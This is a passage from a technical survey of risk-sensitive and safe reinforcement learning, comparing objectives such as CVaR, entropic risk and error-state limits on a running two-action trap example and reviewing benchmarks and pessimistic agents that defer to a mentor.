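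Variance also doesn't track danger very well. The variance of one risky step in the two-action example would be the same if the trap probability were 99% instead of 1%. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, found the same problem in a grid world, where a policy that headed for the dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed straight for the goal.

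When the trap probability is 1%, the mean-variance agent prefers the careful action on a single step only if λ exceeds 24.7. The entropic agent switches at β = 4.6, which corresponds to λ = 2.3 in the expansion. The thresholds differ because mean-variance omits the expansion's remaining terms, which contain most of the information about rare disasters.

Mihatsch and Neuneier add caution to Q-learning without choosing a function of the return. Their method multiplies the temporal-difference error by 1 − κ if it is positive and by 1 + κ if it is negative, with κ between −1 and 1. At κ = 0 this is standard Q-learning, and as κ approaches 1 the agent becomes a worst-case agent. On one step of the two-action example, the agent prefers the careful action once κ exceeds 0.98, the value at which a negative error counts 99 times as much as a positive error of the same size. The method is easy to implement,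 and its estimates converge under the usual conditions. However, Geibel and Wysotzki object that there is no explicit formula for how κ affects the values, so a designer has trouble predicting how much safety a given κ provides.

### The probability of an error state

Geibel and Wysotzki hold that risk need not depend on the spread of the return. Their example is a chemical plant that may explode if the temperature or pressure gets too high. The return measures the plant's yield, and they consider it inappropriate to include the harm from an explosion in the same number when lives are at stake. A large negative reward for explosions would make the agent avoid them, but the operator still wouldn't know how likely an explosion was.

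One approach marks certain states as error states and defines the risk of a policy as the probability of ever entering one. The agent maximises its expected return among the policies whose risk stays below a limit ω. This is a constrained MDP in which the constrained signal is 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise.

The risk has no discount factor. In the two-action example, an agent that always takes the risky action eventually enters the trap with probability 1, so any limit below 1 rules this policy out, whereas a limit of 0.1 on the discounted cost allowed it at γ = 0.9. Over ten steps, the same policy enters the trap with probability 9.6%. A limit of 5% allows five risky actions, which have a combined risk of 4.9%, and the agent will take all five because the objective doesn't reward it for staying further below the limit.

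Geibel and Wysotzki's learning algorithm maximises ξ × value − risk, where ξ is a weight. It starts at ξ = 0, which gives the safest policy, and raises ξ until the risk exceeds the limit ω. They call the algorithm heuristic. They applied it to a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, where the controller had to keep the outflow steady and the tank's level and concentrations within their permitted ranges. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applies the same kind of limit to larger problems by combining tree search with a learned predictor. At each step, a linear program picks the action from a small sampled tree of possible futures.

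### The average of the bad tail

Another family of objectives is based on the worst fraction α of returns. The value at risk is the return at the upper edge of this fraction. It is essentially Heger's α-value and likewise does not measure how bad the returns below it are. Over ten undiscounted steps of the two-action example, the 5% value at risk is 10 whether the agent always takes the careful action or always takes the risky one.

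Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst share α of runs, so it depends on how bad those runs are. For the careful policy, the 5% CVaR is still 10. For the risky policy, it is about 4.1, because in the worst 5% of runs the agent enters the trap within roughly the first five tries and gets a return between 0 and 10.

The usual way to compute CVaR is a formula by R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev:

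CVaR at α = max over b of ( b − (1/α) E[(b − return)⁺] )

Here (x)⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The formula subtracts 1/α points for every point by which a run falls short of the target b. The best target is the value at risk. In the ten-step example, b is 10 and the average shortfall of the risky policy is 0.296, so the result is 10 − 20 × 0.296, or about 4.1.

The formula helps because it replaces the tail with an ordinary average. For a fixed b, the agent minimises its expected shortfall, and the program can then search for the best b. But the agent has to keep track of the reward it has already collected, since whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how far it still is from the target. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) adds the same kind of memory to an agent that maximises the probability of reaching a fixed return, such as a driver who wants to arrive before a deadline. That objective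 is better suited to deadlines than to disasters, because it treats falling just short of the target as no better than a catastrophe.

On one step of the two-action example, CVaR prefers the careful action only for α below 0.02. At exactly 0.02, half of the tail is the trap and the other half gives a reward of 2, so the tail averages 1, the same as the careful action. A 5% CVaR agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore take the risky action every time, even though that policy scores 4.1 under the same objective applied to the whole run, compared with 10 for the careful policy. The time span over which a designer measures risk can matter as much as α.

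### Risk aversion as distrust of the model

A second interpretation links these objectives to robust MDPs. A risk-averse agent behaves as if an adversary had distorted the probabilities, and each objective limits the adversary differently.

For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α. It lowers the expected reward most by moving probability to the worst outcomes until each reaches its limit. At α = 5%, it can raise the trap probability on one step from 1% to 20%, which lowers the expected reward of the risky action to 1.6. At α = 2%, it can raise the trap probability to 50%, which lowers the expected reward to exactly 1.

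For entropic risk the adversary can choose any probabilities, except that impossible outcomes stay impossible, but it pays for straying from the original ones:

entropic risk = min over q of ( E_q[return] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) )

Here p is the original probabilities, q is the distorted ones, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A larger β reduces the penalty for distortion. At β = ln 99, the adversary raises the trap probability from 1% to 99%. The risky action's expected reward falls to 0.02 and the penalty adds 0.98, so the total is 1, which equals the value of the careful action. Entropic value at risk replaces this penalty with a hard limit of ln(1/α) on the divergence. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise the trap probability from 1% to about 77%, which lowers the risky action's value to 0.46.

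The table shows when each objective prefers the careful action on a single step.

| Objective | Careful action preferred when |
|---|---|
| Average minus λ × variance | λ is above 24.7 |
| Weighted temporal-difference errors | κ is above 0.98 |
| Entropic risk | β is above 4.6 |
| Entropic value at risk | α is below 0.199 |
| CVaR | α is below 0.02 |
| Limit ω on the probability of entering the trap | ω is below 0.01 |

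A setting of 5% thus leads to opposite choices under CVaR and entropic value at risk.

Osogami proved in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012) that the correspondence between risk-averse and robust objectives holds for whole decision processes. If an agent applies CVaR at every step, its best policy is the same as that of a robust agent whose adversary can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α. Maximising entropic risk over the whole run is equivalent to facing an adversary that is penalised for divergence at every step. For CVaR of the whole return, Chow, Tamar and colleagues showed in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) that the adversary has a single limit on its modelling errors across the run.

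A designer can use these results to translate a preference about risk into a statement about model error. For example, a designer who estimates the trap probability at 1% but suspects it could be as high as 20% can express that doubt for a single step with a 5% CVaR. However, neither CVaR nor entropic risk protects against a danger to which the model assigns zero probability, and the same is true of uncertainty sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

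### Measuring risk once or at every step

Applying CVaR once to the return of the whole run gives static CVaR. Applying it at every step, to the reward plus the value of what follows, gives nested CVaR:

Q(s,a) = CVaR at α of ( r + γV(s′) ), with V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

The nested version is easier to plan with. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) notes that its best policy depends only on the current state, whereas the static version's also depends on the reward earned so far. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, use the nested version in Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state. Their algorithms store a distribution of outcomes for each action instead of an average. The paper proves that the error in the estimated nested value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, apart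 from error from storing the distributions approximately.

Static and nested CVaR can lead to different actions at the same α. Suppose the two-action example runs for ten undiscounted steps under nested 5% CVaR, and let V be the value of the steps after the current one. The careful action scores 1 + V. The risky action scores 0.8 × (2 + V), because the trap makes up one fifth of the worst 5% of outcomes. The risky action is better whenever V is below 3. V is 0 on the last step, 1.6 on the second-to-last and 2.88 on the third-to-last, so the agent takes the risk on all three. One step earlier V is 3.9, so the agent is careful on that step and all earlier ones. The best plan under static 5% CVaR takes the risk only on the last two steps and scores 10.8, compared with 10.6 for taking it on the last three.

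Nested CVaR is thus the less cautious objective here, although Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) say in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that it often leads to overly conservative behaviour. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) note in *Return Capping* that it can be either too cautious or not cautious enough. Its value is hard to interpret because it does not describe the tail of the total return. A designer who wants the worst 5% of journeys to go as well as possible needs static CVaR.

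One problem with static CVaR is that an agent may make a plan and later prefer to abandon it. Suppose the agent maximises static 1% CVaR and has a 1% chance of losing 100 points before it makes a single choice between a careful and a risky action. The worst 1% of runs are then exactly those in which it loses the points, and the objective is the average return over those runs. The agent therefore plans to take the risky action after a loss, because that gives an average of −98.02, while the careful action gives −99. But if it recalculates 1% CVaR for the remaining step once the loss has happened, the risky action scores 0 and the careful one scores 1, so it now prefers the careful action.

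This reversal is called time inconsistency. In the other 99% of runs, both actions are equally good under the original plan, because even the trap would leave the agent far above the tail. Under static CVaR, an agent that has had good luck early on may therefore have no reason to be cautious. Nested CVaR avoids the reversal by construction, and so does entropic risk without discounting.

Static CVaR is harder to optimise because it requires memory of past rewards. To simplify the problem, Chow and colleagues based an algorithm on a step-by-step decomposition of CVaR. Muni and colleagues report that two later papers, from 2023 and 2025, showed that this decomposition does not recover the best policy.

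### The cost of learning from bad runs

An agent that maximises CVaR learns only from its worst runs, so it needs many more of them. The standard method is a policy gradient, which adjusts the parameters of a policy, often a neural network, in the direction that improves the objective. One update for CVaR goes as follows:

1. The agent completes N runs, and the program records their returns.
2. The program estimates the value at risk q from these returns.
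3. It discards every run with a return above q.
4. For each remaining run, it calculates how the parameters affect the probability of the actions taken, and multiplies the result by the return minus q. This factor is zero or negative, so the update makes the actions in the worst runs less likely.

With 400 runs and α at 5%, only 20 runs inform the update. At 1%, only four do.

In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) identified a more serious problem than waste, called "blindness to success". In their Guarded Maze, an agent earns 16 points for reaching a target. The short path passes a zone where, in 20% of runs, a guard demands a payment that averages 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and has the best 5% CVaR. During training the agent took the long path in up to half of its runs, but none of those runs was among the worst 5%,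 so the program discarded them. Usually, every run in the tail had wandered without reaching the target and returned −32. The return minus q was then zero for all of them, so the agent learned nothing.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that escape from this state is very unlikely. If the worst quarter of runs all have the same return and α is 5%, the probability of escaping within a million updates of 400 runs each is below one in ten million. Their remedy starts by training on the average over all runs and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α, so the agent sees its successes early on. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions are dangerous and creates them more often. In the maze, gradual narrowing alone led the agent to the short path, and with the sampler alone the agent missed the long one. The agent found the long path only when the two were combined. In a driving game, the combined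 method reduced the cost in the worst 1% of runs by 28% compared with the baselines. The method requires some control over the training conditions, such as the behaviour of the car ahead.

Return capping, the method of Mead and colleagues, needs no such control. It keeps all the runs but treats any return above a cap C as equal to C. They proved that if C is the value at risk of the policy with the highest CVaR, then maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. This follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, because a capped return equals C minus any shortfall below C. In the ten-step example with α at 5%, the right cap is 12. Eight careful steps and two successful risky ones earn 12, so a third risky step adds danger without raising the capped return.

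Nobody knows the right cap in advance, so the algorithm gradually moves it towards the current policy's value at risk, without going below a chosen minimum. In a harder version of the Guarded Maze, return capping found the best path in all six training runs. The standard CVaR policy gradient never reached the target, and a stronger baseline built by Mead and colleagues found the best path in two of six runs. In a version of the maze with discrete squares, the stronger baseline always succeeded but needed about twice as many steps as return capping. On a driving task, the two methods performed similarly, except that the baseline failed outright in two of eight runs.

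The agent's performance was sensitive to the choice of minimum cap. In both mazes, the theoretically correct minimum made the agent settle on the short path, and a much lower one worked better because it left the agent free to explore. In a lunar landing task, the agent needed a minimum taken from an ordinary risk-neutral policy, which took 400,000 steps to train. The proof therefore shows what the agent should maximise once the cap is right, but not how to reach the right cap.

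Muni and colleagues address a related weakness in the standard way of giving the agent a memory. That approach, which Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced in 2011, adds the gap to the target b to the agent's state but gives no reward until the end of the run. The agent then has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the shortfall. Muni and colleagues instead pay the agent at each step for the part of the gap that it has just closed:

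new reward = b⁺ − (b − r)⁺, after which the remaining gap is (b − r)/γ

Without discounting, if the gap is 3 points, a first reward of 2 counts in full, but a second reward of 2 counts as only 1. The discounted sum of the new rewards ranks policies the same way the final shortfall does, so the objective is unchanged. The 2026 paper proved that repeated Bellman updates with the new reward converge from any bounded starting values, whereas with the old reward they can converge to zero everywhere. A program still has to round the gap to a grid, and the error depends on how fine the grid is, but a single training run produces policies for every level of α. Without discounting, the new reward is the same as the adjusted reward in return capping, so the paper also provides some of the theory behind that 2025 method.

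When an agent learns to maximize static CVaR, its regret is the total CVaR it loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (Chen, 2026) proves that the main term in the regret of an existing optimistic algorithm grows as √(SAK/α) in small environments with S states and A actions, where the agent knows the rewards and starts each episode from the same state. This matches the known lower limit up to logarithmic factors, so the growth as α shrinks is unavoidable. The earlier analysis gave √(SAK)/α unless the returns followed a sufficiently smooth distribution, a condition that examples like the two-action one don't meet. Under the new bound, reducing α from 5% to 1% requires about five times as many episodes for the same average regret, rather than 25 times as many.

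Chen's proof uses the fact that a target of 0 is always available and has no shortfall. The algorithm picks a higher target only if the estimated average shortfall is at most α, which keeps the variance of the shortfall small. But in an environment with two states, two actions and ten steps, the main term dominates only after about 64 million episodes at α = 5%, leaving out constants and logarithms. We can therefore infer little from the result about early learning.

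In *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR to the regret itself. They draw an environment at random, let an algorithm learn in it for K episodes, and ask how much average reward it loses in the worst share α of such trials. An ordinary risk-neutral algorithm keeps this loss to order H√(SAK) × ln(1/α), up to other logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode. For three states and small α, they prove that no algorithm can do better than order H√(AK ln(1/α)). As α shrinks, the risk-neutral algorithm's loss therefore grows at most logarithmically in 1/α, much more slowly than in Chen's setting. This is because regret here compares average returns, so the tail contains trials in which the algorithm was slow to find the policy with the best average. An algorithm can do well by this measure and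 still end up with a policy that takes the risky action.

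## Does a cautious objective protect an agent that is still learning?

The risk-averse objectives lead to sensible choices in the two-action example when the agent knows the trap probability. An agent that is still learning has only an estimate from its experience so far.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

Suppose an agent starts the two-action example without knowing about the trap. It tries both actions and calculates the 5% CVaR of each from its records. If it is still outside the trap, every risky action so far has given a reward of 2. The worst 5% of those rewards therefore average 2, and so do the worst 1%. The entropic risk is 2 at every β, the variance is zero, and the lowest recorded reward is 2. The careful action scores 1 on the same measures except variance, which is zero for both actions. An agent that relies on these estimates will choose the risky action, however risk-averse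 its designer makes it.

Waiting for more data doesn't help much. After n trials without falling into a trap, the agent can rule out a trap probability of p or more with 95% confidence if (1−p)ⁿ is below 0.05. To bring the bound down to 0.001, it needs about 3,000 such trials. But if the true probability is 1%, its chance of surviving 3,000 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or about 8 in 100 trillion. A fleet of agents that share their records could do better, though it would still have to lose at least one agent to learn about the trap. If 300 of them each try the risky action once, there is a 95% chance that at least one falls into the trap, and the others can learn from it.

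García and Fernández make a similar point about objectives that limit the probability of an error state. The agent learns this probability from experience, so it has to repeatedly visit error states, such as helicopter crashes or bankruptcies, before it can estimate the risk well enough to avoid them. They conclude that no agent can avoid all undesirable situations in a high-risk environment without some outside knowledge. Cohen and Hutter raise the same objection to robust MDPs. The theory assumes that the agent knows the approximate transition probabilities everywhere, and to learn them it would have to observe every failure that the robust policy is supposed to prevent.

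### Safe policies and safe training

According to García and Fernández, most methods that change the objective aim to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but not to keep the agent safe while it learns. OpenAI set a stricter goal with *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks. It wanted agents to learn to avoid accidents "without actually having to experience them".

In these tasks a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while it keeps away from hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. Each step with an unsafe contact has a cost of 1, which the environment reports separately from the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defend this separation because a designer who instead subtracts a penalty from the reward can't tell before training how large it must be to give the desired level of safety.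 They reject risk measures on the return for the same reason, since the return mixes task success with safety.

The benchmark measures the final policy's reward and cost, and also the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms on 18 tasks, with three training runs per task. Two of the algorithms, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, maximise reward minus a penalty on cost, and raise the penalty whenever the average cost is above its limit. By the end of training, their average cost above the limit was about 2% to 3% of that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs. Their cost rate was still about 25% of PPO's. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the cost rate also includes costs within the limit. Even so, a nearly compliant final policy is clearly weak evidence that few unsafe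 contacts came before it.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate also has weaknesses. Bad behaviour at the start can have little effect on the rate of a very long run, and a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

### A limit on the worst runs

The methods above limit the average cost. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) show in *WCSAC* why that may not be enough. Suppose a run has two steps, each move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 on each step has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but 81% of its runs have a cost of 2, which is over it.

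Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), limits the CVaR of the cost instead. Despite the name, it doesn't use the worst case in Heger's sense. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that trains a policy and rewards it for keeping some randomness in its actions. Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores the states, actions, rewards and costs.
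2. One neural network estimates the future reward. Two others estimate the mean and the variance of the future cost.
3. The program treats the cost as normally distributed and calculates its CVaR. At α = 0.1, this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations.
4. If the CVaR is above the limit, the program gives safety more weight in the next update of the policy, and otherwise it gives safety less.

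Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on two Safety Gym navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15 per run. They trained each agent for three million steps, repeated the training three times, and evaluated the final policies in 300 test runs. The table gives the results for the task with a fixed layout.

| Method | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 10% of runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
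| SAC without a limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC with a limit on average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |
| Random actions | 49.1 | 431.6 | −20.10 |

The agent with a limit on average cost met that limit, but its worst tenth of runs had more than twice the cost of the worst tenth for the agent with no limit. WCSAC at α = 0.1 was the only method that kept the cost of the worst tenth below 15, and it earned less reward as a result. The exact figures are uncertain because there were three training runs per method and only 30 test runs in the worst tenth.

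A lower α, meaning more caution, also led to fewer violations during training. This is consistent with the argument about unseen disasters, because hazards in Safety Gym are frequent and mild. An agent that drives into one loses a point per step and drives out again, or at worst stays stuck until the run ends, so it soon has plenty of data on the danger. Early trajectories show agents doing this. Yang and colleagues state that an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot strictly meet the constraint while it explores.

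Rare disasters are harder for WCSAC. If the agent has never incurred a cost, networks that fit its data perfectly give a mean and a variance of zero, so the estimated CVaR is zero at every α. The normal approximation is also a poor model of rare events. If a crash costs 1 and happens in 1% of runs, the approximation gives a CVaR of 0.22 at α = 5%, close to the correct value of 0.2. At α = 1% it gives 0.28, but the correct value is 1.

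### Newer benchmarks

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the OpenAI tasks and has become a common test. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) selected, violations include touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and driving too fast. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares its methods with WCSAC and others on Safety-Gymnasium, points out that the benchmark's cost limits apply to the expected total. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst runs are safe.

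In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved such tasks to graphics processors, which made training up to 200 times faster. They trained seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 500 million steps per run and usually with ten runs per setting. PPO-Lagrangian ended below the cost limit in 96% of task and level combinations, compared with 12% for ordinary PPO, but it rarely earned the most reward among the safe methods. Agents that had to learn from camera images failed to solve most tasks.

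These percentages describe final policies, and all the methods limit expected cost, so Tomilin and colleagues do not show how an objective like CVaR would compare. Training took half a billion steps. A graphics processor can easily simulate that many, but no physical robot could take them, least of all with a policy that starts out close to random.

The largest reported reductions in violations during training come from adding outside knowledge. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a filter that blocks unsafe actions. On Safety Gymnasium, the filter greatly reduced or eliminated violations during training, and the agent performed its tasks at least as well as the constrained methods used for comparison. The improvement came mainly from the filter, which someone had to design in advance to detect unsafe actions, and not from the agent's objective.

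### A pessimist about unknown worlds

An agent that uses CVaR or entropic risk treats its estimated probabilities as correct. An agent can instead be averse to model uncertainty and assume that an action it knows little about may be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's idealised version of this agent doesn't need an ergodic or even a Markov environment, because its world-models may depend on the entire history.

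The agent starts with a prior probability for each world-model in a countable set and updates these probabilities after every observation. A pessimism level β between 0 and 1, unrelated to the β of entropic risk, determines how many models it considers. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models from most to least probable, and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds β.
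2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected return that any of these models gives. It picks the policy for which this number, the pessimistic value, is highest.
3. It decides whether to hand the choice to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted policy. To do so, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

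The uncertainty set comes from the agent's beliefs rather than from a distance around one reference model. A 95% pessimistic agent guards against the worst of the models that make up 95% of its belief. As it learns, models that fit its observations poorly lose probability and drop out of the set.

Cohen and Hutter use this agent to address failures that nobody has thought of, which designers cannot prevent with handwritten safety constraints. They define an event as any set of histories that each end in an action. The event happens when the agent's actual history, including the action just taken, belongs to the set. It is unprecedented if it has never happened. Such an event could be "the agent disables its own brakes" or "the agent takes the risky action".

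Their main safety theorem says that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes a given unprecedented event. At most, the mentor may cause it. The proof relies on an imaginary twin of the true environment, which behaves identically until the event happens and then pays zero reward for ever. If w is the prior probability of this twin, then

probability that the agent never causes the event first ≥ 1 − (1−β)/w.

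The argument has four steps:

1. Until the event happens, the true environment and its twin predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can therefore change the ratio of their probabilities.
2. The probability that the agent assigns to the true environment is unlikely ever to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value, for example, is at most 1%. The twin's probability falls only in the same proportion.
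3. The models that the agent ignores have a total probability below 1−β. If the twin's probability is higher than that, the agent must be taking the twin into account.
4. In the twin, an action that causes the event is worth zero. The agent therefore picks an action with a positive pessimistic value, or calls the mentor if there is none.

If the twin starts with a probability of 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.999%. The required β can be lower if the mentor makes all the decisions at first, because the agent can then gather evidence for the true environment before it acts alone. If the twin's probability rises to 0.09 in that time, a β of 99.91% is enough.

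The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The true environment must be among the agent's world-models, and the mentor must be among its models of mentors. Every actual reward must be at least slightly above zero. A program with limited time and memory must be able to recognise the event, although nobody has to write that program. If the event is a catastrophe, we must also trust the mentor not to cause it. The calculations are intractable for any rich set of models, so Cohen and Hutter offer the agent as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

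Choosing β is also hard. For each event, some β is high enough, but its value depends on the prior probability of that event's twin, which nobody can calculate for an event nobody has imagined. The guarantee covers only one event at a time, so with a thousand separate catastrophes to avoid, the chances of failure can add up.

### Why the pessimist needs a mentor

Suppose the mentor in the two-action example always takes the careful action and, to meet the theorem's assumptions, the trap gives a tiny reward instead of 0. Taking the risky action is then an unprecedented event. With β high enough, the agent will probably never take it, so it avoids a trap it has never seen. None of the risk-averse objectives in the earlier sections could avoid such a trap from the agent's own records.

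The cautious agent would avoid the risky action even if it were harmless and gave a reward of 2 forever. The agent could rule out ruin only by trying the action, and the possibility of ruin is its reason not to try. Because pessimism discourages exploration, Cohen and Hutter introduce a mentor. The agent can see the results of the mentor's actions without having to choose those actions itself.

They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. These results hold only in the limit and give no bound on how long either takes. Kosoy's delegative algorithm also relies on a mentor and has a regret bound under narrower assumptions.

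The agent improves on its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor takes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, "heads" gives a reward of 1, "tails" gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. But as β approaches 1, the probability that it ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, provided that a program within the complexity limits can recognise such actions.

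How much this limits the agent's performance depends on how good the mentor is. Cohen and Hutter suggest, informally, that a 99% pessimistic agent could often beat a human, because people frequently overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. This is plausible where success depends on noticing patterns in familiar behaviour, but less so where the best policy requires a manoeuvre that no human has tried.

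### Caution from disagreement

*Learning to Be Cautious* offers a practical counterpart for an agent that meets something new after training. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues train many neural networks to predict rewards from the same data, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions are similar in familiar situations and vary more in unfamiliar ones, so they use this variation to measure model uncertainty.

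The program repeatedly draws N of these networks, averages the k least favourable predictions, and adjusts the policy to do better under that average. With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent optimizes for the worst of 20 predictions; with k = N = 10, it optimizes for the average of all 10. For large N, the method approximates CVaR at level k/N, with the tail made up of possible reward functions rather than unlucky runs.

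In the first experiment in *Learning to Be Cautious*, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. It can also ask for help, which always gives a reward of 0.25. After training, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters instead. The networks' reward predictions match for asking for help but differ for every other action, so a cautious policy shifts towards asking for help.

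When the program optimised the policy for one image at a time, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images, 46 times as often as an agent that trusted its predictions. It asked for help on 68% of letters, and the letters it guessed on mostly looked like digits, such as "o" or "s". It asked on less than 2% of ordinary digits. When one policy had to cover all the images together, the agent asked for help much less often, on 29% of clothing images and 3% to 6% of letters.

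In a driving task that required planning ahead, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but could also appear on it afterwards. The cautious agents then slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, while the others drove at nearly full speed. Some of the networks had generalised from the penalty for hitting roadside obstacles, so the agents' caution about the new danger came from data about a similar one.

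When rewards were noisy and the agent trained on only 1% of the digits (600 images), making the objective more robust did not make the agent ask for help more often. The networks had not yet learned that asking gives a reliable reward, so asking looked no safer than any other action. With 10% of the data, a more robust objective again led the agent to ask more often. An agent of this type can't be cautious until it has learned which actions are safe, so the objective doesn't protect it at the start of training, when exploration is most dangerous.

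The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions move it between states and is unsure only about rewards. An agent that doesn't know how likely an action is to lead to a trap, as in the two-action example, is unsure about transitions. The paper leaves that case to future work.

### Pessimism that confirms itself

A suitable prior can make an agent cautious from its first step, but the agent may then be too cautious to learn. Suppose an agent knows that the risky action may lead to a trap, and starts by treating every trap probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its estimate of the probability is one half at first and 1/(n+2) after n trials without a trap. If it maximises the 5% CVaR of a single step, it will take the risky action only when the estimate is below 2.5%, which requires more than 38 such trials. The agent therefore never tries the action, and its estimate stays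 at one half.

If the action is harmless, the agent loses 1 point of reward on every step forever. It never discovers its mistake, because all its data come from the careful action. The same problem arises for any pessimistic agent that can learn about an action only by taking it. A designer could force the agent to try the action 39 times, but if the true trap probability is 1%, the agent has a 32% chance of falling into the trap during those trials.

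Optimistic mistakes, by contrast, tend to get corrected, because an agent that overrates an action tries it, gets less reward than expected and lowers its estimate. This is why R-MAX and similar algorithms can find good policies without a mentor. Cohen and Hutter derived their pessimist from an earlier optimistic agent by Sunehag and Hutter, which picks the policy with the highest value under the most favourable of the models it considers. The pessimist uses the least favourable model instead, which makes it avoid novelty rather than seek it out.

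In the two-action example, the optimistic agent takes the risky action as long as it considers it plausible that the action is harmless, and each trial without harm makes this more plausible. The agent learns that it was wrong only once it is in the trap.

### Optimistic search for a cautious policy

Some methods give the agent a cautious goal, such as a high CVaR, but make it optimistic about how well untried actions might serve that goal. For each action, the agent calculates the highest CVaR consistent with its data, then takes the action with the highest value. As the agent gathers more data, these values fall towards the true ones, so it eventually settles on a cautious policy. Ramtin Keramati and colleagues combined optimism and CVaR in this way in 2020. The CVaR algorithm that Chen analysed and the robust algorithm ORBIT also explore optimistically.

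This solves the problem of self-confirming pessimism, because the agent tries actions that look dangerous but might not be. It doesn't make the search itself safe. At the start of the two-action example, the data are consistent with the risky action being harmless, so the agent takes it immediately. It must take that action about 300 times to have a 95% chance of falling at least once, and it must fall several times to estimate the probability of a fall well. Episodes limit the damage from each fall, but in a single continuous run the first fall would end any useful learning.

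## Why can the policy with the best average ruin a single agent?

An expected return is an average over all the runs a policy might produce, but a deployed agent gets only one of them. If the agent works for a long time, its owner may care more about the average reward along that single run. The two averages are equal in some environments, but in others the policy that maximises the average over runs leaves almost every agent with nothing.

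### Many agents or one long run

For a fixed policy, E[r_t] is the average reward of very many agents at step t, and the time average is the limit of (r₁ + … + r_T)/T as T grows, along one agent's run. A reward process is reward-ergodic if these two averages are equal. Baumann and colleagues' strict definition requires this at every step t, for almost every agent. Their looser, asymptotic definition only requires E[r_t] to approach the time average as t grows.

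Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 for each step in the hall, and tosses a fair coin after each step to decide whether to change rooms. If every robot starts in the kitchen, the average reward over robots is 1 at the first step and one half at every later step. The long-run time average is one half for almost every robot, so the process is asymptotically reward-ergodic, but it does not meet the strict definition because the average over robots differs at the first step.

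A fixed policy turns a finite MDP into a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. Baumann and colleagues prove that the rewards are asymptotically ergodic if this chain has a single recurrent class and does not go round in a fixed cycle. The probability of being in each state then settles to a long-run value that does not depend on the starting state, and one long run visits the states in the same proportions. The strict definition holds if, in addition, every state belongs to the recurrent class and the starting state is drawn at random according to those proportions.

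An environment with a trap does not satisfy the strict definition. If every agent in the two-action example always takes the risky action, the average reward across agents is 1.98 at the first step, but the time average is 0 for almost every agent. The asymptotic definition still holds, because the average across agents at step t is 2 × 0.99ᵗ, which also falls to 0. An average over a long enough horizon therefore accounts for the danger, which is why a high γ was enough to make an informed agent careful.

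A one-off gamble also violates the asymptotic definition. Suppose an action has a 0.99 probability of giving a reward of 2 on every later step, and otherwise leads to the trap. The average reward over agents stays at 1.98 per step forever, but each agent gets either 2 or 0. The chain now has two recurrent classes, and the initial gamble determines which one the agent ends up in.

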